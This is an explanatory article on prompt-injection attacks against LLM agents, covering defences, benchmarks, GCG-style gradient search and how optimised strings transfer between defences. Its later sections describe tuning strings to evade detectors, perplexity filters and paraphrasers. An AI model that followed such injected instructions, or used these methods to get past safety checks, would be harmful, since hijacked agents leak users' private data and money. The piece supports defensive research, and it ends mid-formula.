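# Automatically optimised adversarial strings against LLM agents and their transfer across defences

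## Agents, injected text and the defences under test

An LLM agent is a language model that carries out a user's task by calling tools, such as a mail client, a web browser or a payment service, and reading what they return. Strangers can write to many of the places those tools read from. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in an email, a web page or a shared file, and the agent reads and acts on them while working on the user's task.

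The programmer Simon Willison popularised the name "prompt injection" in September 2022, when attackers wrote their texts by hand. Researchers now also generate such texts automatically, with procedures that try many wordings, score each one and build on the best. The result is an adversarial string, which is text added to, or wrapped around, an injected instruction to make the agent obey it. An attack that uses text found by such a search is called an optimised attack, while a static attack uses the same prewritten text against every target. Several kinds of defence now protect agents against these strings, and a string tuned against one defence may or may not transfer to (work against) another.

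### One request, one stranger's email

Suppose Maria asks her assistant to summarise her unread mail. The software around the model first assembles a text consisting of a system message, which sets out the assistant's role and lists the available tools, followed by Maria's request. To read the mailbox, the model must write a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a function (such as one that fetches unread mail) and its arguments. The software runs the function, appends the result to the text and runs the model again. Agents typically repeat this cycle of reasoning, action and observation until the task is complete (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*).

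Eight messages come back, and seven are ordinary. The eighth is from a stranger, and after a plausible greeting it tells the assistant to forward the rest of the inbox to an outside address. If the attack fails, Maria gets her summary, perhaps with a remark about an odd email. If it works, the model's next output is another tool call, this time to the send-mail function, and the software runs it just as it ran the request to fetch mail. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same scenario to describe the threat to Google's Gemini models. The attacker in that scenario knows that the user regularly asks for a mail summary, and needs only to send an email.

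A model can confuse a stranger's sentence with Maria's largely because of the format of its input. The software has to turn the whole conversation into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. It uses a chat template, a pattern specific to each model that puts role markers before the system message, the user's words and each tool result. As Hofer and colleagues point out, nothing in the model's architecture separates these parts. The email passes through the same attention mechanism as the request. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, call the input a "boundary-less" stream of tokens. The role markers are also tokens in that stream, and they affect how the model treats each part only because of its training.

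Mixing commands and data in one channel is an old security flaw. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) traces it back to payphones that carried control tones on the same line as the caller's voice, so callers could get free calls with a toy whistle of the right pitch. SQL injection exploits the same flaw in databases that accept commands and data in one string. Database engineers solved it by passing the command template and the data as separate arguments, but ordinary language models have no separate input for data.

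A further difficulty, with no counterpart in SQL, is that the agent should follow some instructions in outside content. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a checkout page that tells the customer to log in first. An agent that ignored every such instruction would be safe from injection but unable to complete the purchase.

### Injection and jailbreaking

Many of the automatic search methods began in research on jailbreaking, which writers often conflate with indirect injection. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get output that the developer has trained the model to refuse. This can harm the public or breach the developer's policies. In an indirect injection, a third party attacks the user through data the agent reads, compromising the user's privacy, money or files. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) make much the same distinction in *The Attacker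 Moves Second*.

Injected text also need not be harmful in itself. Hines and colleagues observe that a request to transfer fifty dollars to a numbered account is harmless when it comes from the account holder but an attack when it comes from an email. Training a model to refuse toxic or dangerous requests therefore does little to prevent injection. According to Shi and colleagues, even a perfectly safe model could follow injected instructions because they appear legitimate to it.

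### The defences

A detector is a separate classifier or model that flags suspicious text before the agent acts on it. Some detectors are small models fine-tuned on examples of injections. Many studies use a version of the language model DeBERTa, which returns a probability that a tool result contains an attack. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, flag anything above 0.5. Prompted detectors need no special training, because the operator asks a general model whether the text contains an injection, yes or no. False alarms can be frequent. When Shi and colleagues ran a prompted classifier on ordinary spam without injections, it flagged 82.1% of cases with one Gemini 1.5 model and 31.1% with another. They suspect the cause is the classifier's earlier training on content-policy violations, which spam resembles.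 They also tried a version that never sees the retrieved text and judges only whether the proposed tool call fits the user's request. It would catch the forwarding of Maria's inbox, but if she had asked the agent to forward her work mail, a call that forwarded it to the wrong address might look plausible.

Perplexity filters are detectors of a simpler kind. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens it is

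perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens) ).

If the model gave every token a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity would be 20. Random characters have higher perplexity than fluent prose, so a filter that flags text above a threshold can catch the gibberish that some optimisation methods produce. It does little against strings that read as normal English. A short run of gibberish barely raises the perplexity of a long email, so Shi and colleagues also compute perplexity over short windows; 20 tokens worked best on their data. They set their threshold to allow false alarms on 1% of harmless texts. Zhan and colleagues set theirs to the highest perplexity among tool results with unoptimised injections, so that the filter would flag none of those. Code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity and can trigger the filter.

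Several defences change only the prompt. The simplest warns the model not to follow instructions that may appear in retrieved text. Shi and colleagues found a warning placed after the retrieved text much more effective than a similar description placed before it. Their warning told the model not to reveal private information, which would also hinder a user who wants to give a passport number to an airline. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the tool result, so that the request comes last in the prompt.

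Delimiter defences put markers around untrusted text and instruct the model to treat the text between them as data. Hines and colleagues call a family of such techniques spotlighting. Besides plain delimiters, it includes datamarking, which replaces every space in the untrusted text with a special character, and encoding, which converts the text into a scheme such as base64 that a capable model can still read. Hines and colleagues advise against plain delimiters because an attacker who learns the system prompt can write the closing marker into the untrusted text. Encoding made GPT-3.5-Turbo much worse at ordinary language tasks. Google's variant inserts a control token after every eight characters. Shi and colleagues concluded that this works mainly by breaking up the injection's tokens, so they expect little from it in Chinese or Japanese, where one character can carry the meaning of a word.

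Paraphrasing has another model rewrite the retrieved text before the agent sees it. The rewrite seldom preserves an exact sequence of odd tokens, though it may keep an instruction written in plain English. The agent has to wait for the rewrite, which can also lose details.

A hardened model is one that its developer has fine-tuned to ignore instructions in untrusted text. StruQ reserves special tokens to separate the prompt from the data, filters any text that could imitate those separators out of the data, and fine-tunes the model on examples with an extra instruction in the data part. The training minimises −log p(y_w | x), where x is an input with an injection in it and y_w is the response to the legitimate instruction. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, consider this objective incomplete. In an image classifier with a few labels, raising the probability of the right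 label necessarily lowers the others. A language model has so many possible responses that it can become likelier to give y_w without becoming much less likely to give y_l, the response the attacker wants. SecAlign therefore trains on triples (x, y_w, y_l) and teaches the model to prefer y_w to y_l, a technique developers commonly use to fit models to human preferences. The triples need no human labellers, because whoever builds an example already knows which response is right.

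Li and colleagues add system-level defences, which restrict what the agent can do regardless of how it interprets the email, for instance by withholding tools the task does not need. Real products use several of these measures together. A defence configuration is a specific combination of model, prompt, markers, filters and permissions, and changing any part of it gives the attacker a somewhat different target.

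### What the attacker can see

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would alter the output. With black-box access with scores, the attacker cannot see inside the model, but each query returns the probabilities the model assigned to possible tokens, which help show how close a failed attempt came to succeeding. With text-only access, the attacker sees only what the model wrote. Terms vary between studies. Shi and colleagues call access to scores "graybox", and Hofer and colleagues use "black-box" to mean text-only access.

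Attackers also differ in how much they know about the victim. Someone who knows Maria's exact request and the contents of her inbox can tune a string to that one case. Without that knowledge, the attacker needs a universal attack, a single string optimised to work across many user tasks or attacker goals.

An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against a particular defence. Security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows the defence in full, a convention named after the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs. They assume this partly because system prompts leak, many defences are public, and a marker that works only while it is secret stops protecting the user once it gets out. The other reason is that any one fixed attack is easy to stop, as Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *AgentDojo*, so success against a fixed list is weak evidence about the next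 attack. Developers may even have trained their models on the list. Li and colleagues think many newer models have probably seen the most popular injection template in training, so they centred their analysis on slightly older ones.

Chen and colleagues gave their attackers the weights of the SecAlign models, though they concede that real attackers typically don't have them. Nasr and colleagues also give the attacker ample computing power, because they don't consider a few days of GPU time a real barrier. Such tests measure a defence's worst-case performance, not how often an ordinary user would fall victim, which depends on who chooses to attack and what they can find out.

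### Counting successes

The basic measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which the agent performs the attacker's action. ASR@k is the share of test cases in which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the ASR would be 5%, but ASR@10 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. ASR@10 is the more relevant figure for an attacker who can send ten emails. Hofer and colleagues report a measure of this kind, called Success@N, with four attempts.

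Studies also differ in what they count as a successful attack. Shi and colleagues report the success rate of the single best string that each method found, tested on conversations not used in the search. When a detector is present, they count an attack as successful only if the detector missed it. A model too weak to use its tools properly will look secure because it fails at the attacker's task as well as the user's.

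Utility is worth reporting alongside attack success rate, partly because a defence can block attacks while also stopping the agent from completing legitimate tasks. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack, and utility under attack is the share it completes when an injection is present. On AgentDyn, the DeBERTa detector brought the attack success rate against GPT-4o below 1%, but Li and colleagues found that benign utility fell from 53% to zero because the detector could not tell helpful instructions from hostile ones.

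### Three benchmarks

Most of the experiments on agents use one of three public test sets. Each pairs user tasks with attacker tasks.

| | InjecAgent | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| User tasks | 17 | 97 | 60 |
| Attacker tasks | 62 | 27 | 28 |
| Test cases | 1,054 | 629 at first release | 560 |
| Average tools available per user task | 2 | 19.87 | 33.33 |
| Average steps per user task | 1 | 3.49 | 7.10 |
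| Evidence of success | The agent's next one or two tool calls | State of the simulated environment after the run | Attacker's goal carried out in a full run |

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) starts each case after the agent has fetched the poisoned content. Thirty of the attacker tasks do direct harm, such as unlocking a door or moving money, and the attack succeeds if the agent's next action is the harmful call. The other 32 steal data and need two calls. The agent first calls a tool to collect the data, GPT-4 makes up the tool's response, and the agent then sends the data to the attacker. The benchmark has no working mailbox or bank. Because some models produce malformed output, it reports two attack success rates, ASR-all over every output and ASR-valid over the usable ones. The two can differ widely for a model that often garbles its tool calls.

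AgentDojo runs agents through whole tasks in a simulated office workspace, Slack team, travel agency and bank, where an attack can insert its text into emails, files and web pages. After the run, ordinary program code compares the environment with its earlier state to check, for example, whether money has been transferred. Debenedetti and colleagues chose code over a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) evaluates 13 models using the log of tool calls as well as the final state.

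The benchmark has grown since its first release, and Hofer and colleagues report over 900 cases. At least part of the growth comes from *agentdojo inspect*, a modified version listed in the US government's data catalogue. It added workspace attacks that attempt bulk data theft, which are now part of the main benchmark. Success rates from different years may therefore be based on different sets of cases.

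Li and colleagues built AgentDyn on the same pattern because they thought AgentDojo was too easy on defences. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan midway, so a defence can score well by holding the agent to its initial plan. All 60 AgentDyn tasks, spread over shopping, GitHub and daily life, require replanning, and each includes at least one outside instruction that the agent has to follow. *AutoDojo* (2026), a later benchmark, sorts the same 60 requests by how much they leave open, and only 18 are fully specified. The injections are also placed differently. In one AgentDojo task the hostile text is in the main body of a harmless person's own website, where a real outsider could hardly put it, whereas AgentDyn uses an advertising banner. However, AgentDyn's default attack is a static template, which Li and colleagues acknowledge is weak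 against the newest models. They were mainly interested in how much defences reduce utility, so a low ASR on AgentDyn is poor evidence of resistance to optimised strings.

Optimising a string against an agent takes a lot of computation when each candidate is tested in a full run. In the tests for *SecPO* (2026), a method for training hardened models, every candidate string gets a fresh AgentDojo environment, and each query by the adaptive attack runs a complete agent episode, which may take several model turns and tool calls.

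## The optimisation problem and the logic of transfer

An automatic search needs a score that improves before the attack works. Scoring candidates only by whether the assistant forwarded Maria's inbox gives little guidance at first, because nearly all of them fail and every failure gets the same score. An attacker who can read the model's token probabilities can instead score each candidate by how likely it makes the model to begin its reply as if it were about to obey.

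### One string and one case

Let x stand for everything in the agent's context that the attacker cannot change: the system message, the tool list, Maria's request and the seven ordinary emails. Let s be the adversarial string, and C(x, s) the complete input once the software has put the stranger's email in its place. If y* is the output the attacker wants, Hofer and colleagues write the problem as

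s* = arg max over s of P( y* | C(x, s) ),

that is, choose the string that makes y* most probable. Programs usually minimise the negative logarithm instead,

L_attack(s) = −log P( y* | C(x, s) ),

which is lowest at the same string. Raising the probability from one in a million to one in a thousand lowers this loss as much as raising it from one in a thousand to certainty. The search therefore gets credit for early progress that a count of successful attacks would miss.

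The attacker also has to choose y*. The exact tool call is a difficult target because it is long and one misplaced bracket ruins it. On a reduced set of cases, Hofer and colleagues did better with a plain sentence in which the agent agrees to the attacker's task. For one of their agents, Zhan and colleagues used the opening of a sentence in which it resolves to use the attacker's tool. In both designs the loss measures the start of the reply rather than the action the attacker wants, so how often a string produces the target can differ from how often the attack succeeds. Against a hardened version of an agent built on the small open model Vicuna-7B, Zhan and colleagues' strings often produced the target opening, but many data thefts failed at the second tool call, which the loss did not cover. Another method, which writes fluent strings, produced the exact target least often but still had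 a high success rate, because the agent tended to open with a slightly different sentence that meant the same thing.

Researchers met this problem earlier with adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences for image classifiers and got past all of them, although most of the designers had already tried adaptive attacks. Several designers had tested with a loss that reflected attack success so poorly that even a perfect optimiser could have failed to find a working attack.

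### Many tasks, a detector, several defences

For a universal attack, the attacker adds up the single-case objective over k sample cases:

s* = arg max over s of Σᵢ P( y*ᵢ | C(xᵢ, s) ).

Hofer and colleagues state the objective as maximising a sum of probabilities, but their gradient search minimises the average loss, which can rank strings differently. Suppose a lopsided string gives probabilities of 0.90 and 0.01 on two cases, and an even one gives 0.40 on both. The lopsided string has the higher sum (0.91 against 0.80), but the even one has the lower average loss (0.92 against 2.36) because the negative logarithm becomes very large as a probability nears zero.

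When a detector reads the email before the agent does, the string has to get past it as well. Zhan and colleagues add a term for that:

L_joint(s) = α · L_attack(s) + (1 − α) · L_detect(s).

L_detect falls as the detector's confidence that the text is harmless rises, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two losses. If the agent and the detector split text into different tokens, the search alternates between improving one loss and improving the other. Zhan and colleagues' DeBERTa detector flagged 61% of plain injections, but 1% of the optimised ones aimed at the Vicuna agent and 10% of those aimed at a Llama 3 agent.

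An attack's success depends heavily on how the attacker combines the terms of the objective. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) attacks ten methods for detecting altered images. One of these runs the image through a classifier many times, with a different random set of units switched off each time, and flags the image if the answers disagree. Carlini and Wagner first combined the classifier and detector into a single function and attacked that, but the detector still caught 60% of their images. They then used the same access and the same optimiser but summed the ordinary attack loss over several fixed versions of the network, so that every version would give the same wrong label. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

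A similar sum suits an attacker who doesn't know which of several defences the agent uses:

L_multi(s) = Σ_d w_d · L_d(s),

where L_d is the loss against defence d and w_d is the weight the attacker gives it. If all the defences run at once, the attacker needs a joint loss instead, with a term for each filter, computed on the text as it moves through the whole system.

A string tuned on a few defences may work only on those. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe a case from vision in which a defence randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its designers attacked it with images tuned on a small fixed set of resizings, and the classifier kept 32.8% accuracy. When Athalye and colleagues drew fresh resizings during the search, accuracy fell to zero. A fair test of L_multi therefore includes a defence that was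 not in the sum.

### The transfer matrix

A transfer matrix records how often optimised strings succeed against different defences. Each row is the defence the attacker optimised against, and each column is the defence under test. The diagonal shows how strings perform against the defence they were optimised for, and the other entries in those rows show string transfer. An additional row for the plain, unoptimised injection gives the baseline. In the following invented example, each figure is the number of successes in 100 cases.

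| | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised injection | 20 | 40 | 5 |
| String tuned on A | 70 | 42 | 10 |
| Gain from the string | 50 | 2 | 5 |

Measured by gain over the plain-injection baseline, the string transfers better to C than to B. On B it keeps 42 of its 70 successes, but 40 of 100 plain injections already worked there, so the string adds two points. Without the baseline, it seems to transfer well to B and badly to C. Both gains are uncertain because there are so few cases. If the two rows came from separate samples of 100, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points on B and nearly 4 on C.

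A net gain of two is also consistent with the plain injection and the tuned string succeeding on almost the same cases in B, or on entirely different ones. An attacker who could try both would succeed on 42 to 82 cases. Athalye and colleagues recommend scoring each input by the attack that did best on it, which requires results for each case.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, make the same separation between baseline and gain in their definition of transfer. They study attacks built on a surrogate, a stand-in model that the attacker controls, and then used on a target. If the surrogate yields a change δ to an input x, the target's loss is approximately

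ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ · ∇ℓ(x).

Here a high loss means the attacker succeeds. The term ℓ(x) is the target's loss before optimisation, such as the 40 on B, and the second term is the loss that the optimised change adds.

### Two filters in a row

Now suppose A and B are filters that read the same email, the agent acts whenever both let it through, and the string passes A in 70 cases and B in 42. A blocks 30 cases and B blocks 58. If no case is blocked twice, the filters stop 88 between them and 12 get through. If all 30 cases that A blocks are among B's 58, then 42 get through. In general, with pass rates a and b in per cent,

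max(0, a + b − 100) ≤ joint success ≤ min(a, b).

If passing A and passing B were independent, the joint rate would be 0.70 × 0.42, or 29.4%. A designer who multiplies the two rates assumes this independence.

The assumption fails when the figures are attack success rates for whole agents, because the same model sits behind both filters. Suppose the model follows the malicious instruction half the time and each filter independently lets through 80% of attacks. With either filter alone, 40% of attacks succeed. Multiplying those two rates gives 16%, but the true rate with both filters is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 32%. The product is too low because it includes the model's 50% rate twice.

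The range from 12 to 42 is sometimes wrong. A paraphraser changes the text that the next filter reads, so the separate scores no longer apply to the combined system. With ASR@k, a string might get past A on its first attempt and B on its third without getting past both at once, so the lower limit of 12 no longer holds.

Both limits also apply to a fixed string, but an attacker can search for a new one with both filters in place. In computer vision, Athalye and colleagues note that combined defences are usually not much stronger than their strongest part. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a set of image classifiers whose designers had trained each on a different task so that adversarial images would not transfer between them, and accuracy fell from the reported 57% to below 5%. For agents, Zhan and colleagues thought that running several detectors together might catch more attacks, but they did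 not test combined defences.

### Why a string might transfer

A large gain on B could have meant that A and B shared a weakness, such as failing on text that presents the attacker's task as a step the user's task requires. But it could also have meant that the model behind B was weak enough to follow any injection.

The defences might instead change so little that tuning a string on A is effectively tuning it on the undefended model. Nasr and colleagues report something close to this for defences that only alter the prompt. They saw no measurable difference in which types of attack succeeded with and without the defences.

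Selection can also produce apparent transfer. Hofer and colleagues used only strings that had worked at least sometimes on the source model when they tested transfer between models. This is a sensible test of whether a working attack carries over, but it changes the population. The chosen single-task strings succeeded 61.3% of the time on the source, compared with 23.0% in the full experiment, and they may have come from easier cases. Luck inflates the result further when researchers choose the best string using the same cases they report. If 100 useless strings all left B's true rate at 40%, the luckiest would score about 52 out of 100.

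Each pair of explanations predicts a different result for some inexpensive extra test.

| Explanations to separate | Control | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weakness or weak model | Run the plain injection, alone and wrapped in random text, on the same cases in B | If it does as well as the tuned string, the model was weak |
| Shared weakness or defences that change little | Tune a string on the undefended model and test it on A and B | If it matches the string tuned on A, the defences change little |
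| Shared weakness or selection | Test every string the search produced, on fresh cases | If the gain disappears, selection produced it |
| Weak model or defences that change little | Remove the defences and run the plain injection | Frequent success means a weak model; if only tuned strings work, and work equally well with the defences back on, the defences change little |
| Weak model or selection | Run the plain injection on all cases, including those where no string worked | Success throughout means a weak model; success only on the chosen cases means selection |
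| Defences that change little or selection | Run all strings, failures included, with and without the defences | Equal rates over the full set mean the defences change little |

More than one explanation can be true at once. Some of the controls already exist. Zhan and colleagues report results for plain injections and for strings tuned without a defence, and Hofer and colleagues include a random-text baseline.

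The older literature offers theories of what a shared weakness might be. In the approximation that Demontis and colleagues use, an attacker who may change the input by a distance ε gains

ε · cos θ · ‖∇ℓ_target‖,

where θ is the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. The length of the target's gradient measures how sensitive it is to small changes in general, whatever the surrogate. The cosine measures how far the two models are sensitive to the same changes, so it is the part that describes a shared weakness. Demontis and colleagues add a practical factor. If a surrogate's loss shifts a lot when its designer retrains it on a new sample of data, an attack may settle on a quirk of that one surrogate. Simpler surrogates usually vary less and make better stand-ins.

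In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) examined whether similar internal representations help explain why jailbreaks transfer between language models. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models and measured how similarly each pair of models represents harmless text. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 prompts with the closest representations in one model and counted how many were also among the 100 closest in the other. A jailbreak's strength on one model better predicted its success on another when the two models were similar, and no highly similar pair showed weak transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, so similarity can't fully explain it.

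They also trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests. This made the two more similar, and jailbreaks then transferred better from the imitator to the original. This is better evidence than the correlation that similarity causes transfer, but the score counts only prompts that are strong on the imitator, and training can change which prompts those are. The experiment tested jailbreaks between separate models, whereas an agent's defences often surround a single model. Two delimiter defences around the same model share all its weights, so if similarity also explains how injections transfer, strings should transfer easily between them.

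Transfer also seems to depend on where the attacker makes the change. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that, in its experiments on image classifiers, changes to the raw picture carried over to new classifiers, while changes to a classifier's internal layers mostly did not. An injected email changes the raw input, which every defence reads in some form.

### When a string fails to transfer

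The string tuned on A succeeded in only 10 cases on C. This is very weak evidence of how well a string tuned on C would do, and the example has no row for such a string.

Vision researchers often tested defences only against adversarial examples built for the undefended model, and the corrections are well documented. Carlini and Wagner tested a classifier whose designers had trained it to assign adversarial images an extra label. It caught 98.5% of the examples built against the original classifier. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the retrained classifier directly, they succeeded every time, with changes about 10% larger than the original required. Tramèr and colleagues describe a defence that compresses and restores each image before classifying it. Its designers had shown that examples made for the undefended classifier stopped working after compression. Tramèr and colleagues treated the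 compression as part of the model and ran a standard attack on the whole. The attack changed a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 without the defence.

Failed transfer matters if the attacker has no access to C. But someone who knows what kind of defence C is can build a copy to attack. Carlini and Wagner trained two versions of the classifier with the extra label on separate halves of the data, attacked one and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the other. They worked 98% of the time, the same rate as between two undefended classifiers.

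A low figure on the diagonal is better evidence, provided the search worked. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which leave the search without a useful slope to follow but don't make the classifier less vulnerable. They got past six of the seven completely and one partly. One warning sign of obfuscated gradients is that a transferred attack beats a direct one. A defence that recoded pixel brightness in steps kept 80% accuracy under its designers' direct attack, but only 67% on examples transferred from another model. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 30% by using a repaired gradient. In a transfer matrix, the equivalent sign is an entry that exceeds the diagonal entry in its column.

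Athalye and colleagues list five such signs and caution that they may not cover every case. Other researchers nevertheless began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence does not obscure its gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticises this practice because some defences obscure their gradients without showing the signs.

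A search can also stop too early. Another combined classifier kept 48% accuracy in its original evaluation, which used attacks of ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 26% by tripling the step size, then to 10% by running 250 steps, and finally to zero with restarts and a different kind of attack. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be fully automated, because each defence needs its own adjustments. The difficulty is greater with text, where Nasr and colleagues consider gradient methods still unreliable. A low diagonal figure from gradient search alone is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for an agent than for an image classifier.

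### What a proof could cover

Some vision defences come with a certificate, a proof that no change to an image below a stated size can alter its label. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack by Ghiasi and colleagues that makes changes above this limit, still invisible to people, and obtains a false certificate for the altered image. The attack works without breaking the proof because the limit does not match what a person would notice.

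That kind of limit is even harder to choose for text. An attacker can write the whole email, so there is no original for it to stay close to. The formula from Demontis and colleagues implies that a transferred attack can never gain more than a direct one, but only when the loss is nearly linear over the change. Replacing one token with another is a discrete jump, so the linear approximation is not guaranteed to hold. Checking every string is also infeasible, because a wrapper of 30 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10¹⁵⁰ possible forms.

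Narrower statements do hold for text. If a fixed string fails in all of 100 randomly drawn cases, its true success rate on such cases is below about 3%, with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to that string, not to others that a new search might find. Restricting the agent's tools protects against every string, but only for the action removed. If the software gives Maria's assistant no way to send mail, no email can make it send any, but it also cannot send mail for her.

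## Gradient search with full access to the model

An attacker who has the model's weights can use gradients to choose which few of the possible strings to try. Most attacks of this kind derive from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search procedure that Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* to jailbreak chat models. Other researchers later used it to attack agents and their defences.

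### Greedy Coordinate Gradient, step by step

The search starts from a meaningless placeholder, usually a row of exclamation marks, and changes one token at a time. Tokens are discrete, so GCG first rewrites them in a form that has a gradient. The one-hot vector e_i for position i is a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in the place of the current token and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying it by the model's table of token vectors picks out the row for the current token, which is what the model goes on to process. In this form the loss depends smoothly on the entries of e_i, and one backward pass through the model yields

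g_i = ∂L_attack / ∂e_i,

which has one number for every token in the vocabulary. Swapping the current token a for another token b turns one entry of e_i from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. To a first approximation,

change in loss ≈ g_i[b] − g_i[a].

Since g_i[a] is the same for every b, the most promising replacements at position i are the tokens with the lowest g_i[b]. Zou and colleagues kept the best 256 at each of 20 positions, giving a shortlist of 5,120 swaps out of about 640,000 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

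The estimate is rough, because a gradient describes very small changes and a swap is a large one. GCG therefore uses it only to make the shortlist. It then draws 512 swaps at random from that list, runs the model on each resulting string and computes the true loss. The string with the lowest loss becomes the starting point for the next step. This greedy choice compares the 512 candidates only with one another, so the winner can be worse than the string it replaces. A sensible implementation therefore also keeps the best string from the whole run.

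In the original setting, optimising one 20-token suffix took 500 steps of 512 evaluations each, or 256,000 evaluations in total, plus 500 gradient computations. Testing every possible swap at every step would have taken about 320 million evaluations. Each evaluation is a single pass of the model over the prompt and the target output, without generating a reply or calling a tool. A search of this size is therefore practical, while 256,000 full agent runs would not be.

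An older method, AutoPrompt, works in nearly the same way but picks one position at each step and compares replacements only there. With the same number of evaluations, GCG made Vicuna-7B produce an exact harmful string in 88 of 100 cases, compared with 25 for AutoPrompt. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the figures were 57 and 3. To build a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues summed the losses over several requests and added each new request only once the suffix worked on the earlier ones. One suffix built from 25 requests worked on 98% of 100 unseen requests with Vicuna and 84% with Llama 2.

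### From an opening phrase to a tool call

The target in these jailbreaks is an opening phrase that agrees to the user's request and repeats it. A model that begins this way tends to continue, and many different continuations count as success. Far fewer outputs count as success when the target is an agent's tool call, because the function, arguments and format must all be correct.

On the small open model Qwen3-4B, Hofer and colleagues measured an attack success rate of about 13% when the target was a plain sentence of agreement and 5% when it was the exact tool call. The gap narrowed to about 35% against 30% when they counted success as at least one of four attempts working. For their Llama 3 agent, Zhan and colleagues targeted only the start of the tool call, up to the name of the attacker's tool. The model could fill in the arguments itself because the injected instruction already contained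 them. *Heads of Security* (2026) nevertheless targets the complete call, in the native format of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models. It allows a much longer suffix of 120 tokens and includes only attacker goals that a single call can achieve.

The attacker also has to deliver text, but the search works on tokens. When the agent's software converts the text back into tokens, they may differ from the original ones, and the loss computed in the search then no longer applies. Hofer and colleagues discarded every candidate whose tokens changed in this way. They also allowed only printable ASCII characters, so that the string would pass unchanged through the data formats that tools use.

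In Hofer and colleagues' tests on office tasks, adversarial strings worked worst when placed after the request, where jailbreak strings usually go. With 30 tokens, a suffix succeeded about 3% of the time, a prefix about 8%, and a string split between the two positions about 14%. The optimisation used 800 steps of 256 candidates, which took about an hour and a half per string on one H200 GPU. A universal string optimised over 18 cases took almost 22 hours.

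### Eight defences, each with its own attack

Zhan and colleagues used gradient search to test eight defences one at a time. They drew 100 cases from InjecAgent, half involving direct harm and half data theft. They built one agent from Vicuna-7B, with a prompt that set out the cycle of reasoning, action and observation, and another from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model fine-tuned for tool calls. The attacker had the exact prompts and the weights of the agent and any detector.

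Zhan and colleagues tested all eight defences on the Vicuna agent: a fine-tuned detector, a prompted detector, a perplexity filter, a warning in the prompt, delimiters, sandwiching, paraphrasing and fine-tuning on failed attacks. They tested six on the Llama agent, leaving out delimiters and sandwiching because its fixed conversation format already separated tool results from the rest of the conversation.

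For the warning, the delimiters, the sandwich and the hardened model, the attacker can run ordinary GCG with the defence in place, so every loss already reflects the altered prompt or weights. A typical string had 20 tokens and took 500 steps, or about half an hour on one A100 GPU. The other four defences each put a separate check or rewrite between the email and the agent, so the search had to account for it.

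Against the two detectors, Zhan and colleagues used the joint objective, giving equal weight to controlling the agent and to being classified as harmless. For the prompted detector, the second goal meant making a "No" answer likely. The fine-tuned detector missed at least 90% of the optimised injections. The prompted detector, which used the same model as the agent it protected, flagged 34% of plain injections with Vicuna and 72% with Llama. With Vicuna, it flagged none of the optimised injections.

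To get past the paraphrasing defence, the attack used a two-part string designed to survive the rewrite. The search first found a string that worked on the agent without paraphrasing. It then optimised a second string to make the paraphraser faithfully copy the first string and the instruction. This was much harder with Llama, where the second string needed 150 tokens and 2,000 steps.

The perplexity filter called for readable text. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, had developed a gradient method for producing it. GCG revises a string of fixed length in any order, and a change to an early word can spoil the sense of everything after it. AutoDAN writes from left to right, as a language model does, and settles each token before moving to the next. It shortlists candidates with the help of the gradient and then scores each candidate x by

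w · log p(target | prompt, string so far, x) + log p(x | prompt, string so far).

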